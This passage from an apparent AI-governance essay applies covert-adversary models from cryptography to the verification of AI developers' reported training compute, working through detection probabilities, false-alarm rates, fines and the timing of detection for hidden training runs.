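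Cankaya therefore wants devices that check one another to come from different suppliers and share as little code and design as possible. He also warns that an attacker can practise secretly on a replica and use only attacks that work reliably. A shared weakness is therefore more dangerous than a random fault, because the operator would know about it and could exploit it every month. But if the layers really differ, the attacker has to defeat all of them at once, every time.

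### Whether the risk of detection deters cheating

Cryptographers have traditionally designed protocols either for parties that follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, or for parties that might do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) added the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Its protocols guarantee a *deterrence factor* ε. If a strategy would allow successful cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε × *p*. Protocols with an ε of, say, one half are much more efficient than those with an ε close to 1.

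Cankaya applies this model to compute verification and summarises it in a rule. Cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

An openly hostile attacker can try again after each failure, but a single failure is enough to expose a covert attacker. In his view, the verifier can therefore add detection methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk, without having to make it impossible.

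Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, derive a more general condition from the payoffs of honesty (*H*), successful cheating (*C*) and failed cheating (*F*). Honesty pays better if:

ε > (*C* − *H*) / (*C* − *F*)

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could gain €100 million by understating its compute. The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, would be €300 million. If the developer keeps the gain when caught, the chance of detection has to exceed one third to make understating unprofitable on average, which matches Cankaya's rule. If it also loses the gain, the chance has to exceed only one quarter.

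A developer that hides a training run may well keep the gain, because the finished model remains useful after the regulator discovers it. Aumann and Lindell compare this type of situation to letting a bank robber keep the money.

### Excuses and doubtful penalties

Aumann and Lindell require that their protocols almost never flag an honest party as cheating, because otherwise a cheater who is caught could blame a fault in the protocol. Compute checks are unlikely to meet this standard. With 300 checks a month and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest operator would face three or four false alarms a year.

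If both sides have measured the false-alarm rate in advance, a cheating operator can plausibly blame malfunctions for only about as many failures as that rate predicts. If the rate is 0.1%, an operator that falsified another 0.1% of its records would double its alarms and gain only 7,200 chip-hours a month, far too few for a large hidden run. Blaming malfunctions becomes useful if nobody knows the normal rate, or if it is closer to 5%.

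Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could respond to ambiguous findings by first asking for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. It could then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking more samples. The International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes does this by repeating a nuclear facility's whole inventory. If doubts remained, inspectors could examine the operator's code directly or, in extreme cases, demand that it switch off some or all of its chips. The example operator would lose 240,000 chip-hours in a one-day pause.

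They also consider partial penalties for doubtful violations, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation from many small ones. These need care, because penalizing every alarm would punish honest operators several times a year.

The verifier may also have to convince a third party that the operator cheated. Asharov and Orlandi note that the basic covert model doesn't allow this, because the third party can't rule out that the accuser invented the evidence. They add a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. An operator's signed commitment could serve a similar purpose if the operator later revealed data that didn't match it. A reading from the verifier's own power probe would be less persuasive, since the verifier could have altered it.

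Even convincing evidence may not lead to a penalty. If the verifier detects 95% of violations but governments punish only one in five of those, the operator faces a 19% chance of punishment. In the €100 million example, cheating would then be profitable. The European Commission has been able to fine AI providers only since August 2026, so companies have little experience from which to estimate the chance of punishment, and none for a treaty that doesn't yet exist.

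Some gains may be too large for a penalty to deter cheating. If the developer expected to gain €500 million and keep it, a €300 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. A state that expected a lasting military advantage from a hidden model might accept almost any sanction. Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that a covert adversary weighs the risk of detection against the benefit, and may take that risk if the benefit is large enough.

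Detection is most useful against such a state if it comes early enough for others to respond before the model is finished. If the chance of detection is 20% each month, a 20-month run has about a two-thirds chance of being detected in its first five months, with at least three quarters of the training left. If the state had enough unexplained compute to finish in two months, the chance of detecting the run before it ended would be only 36%.
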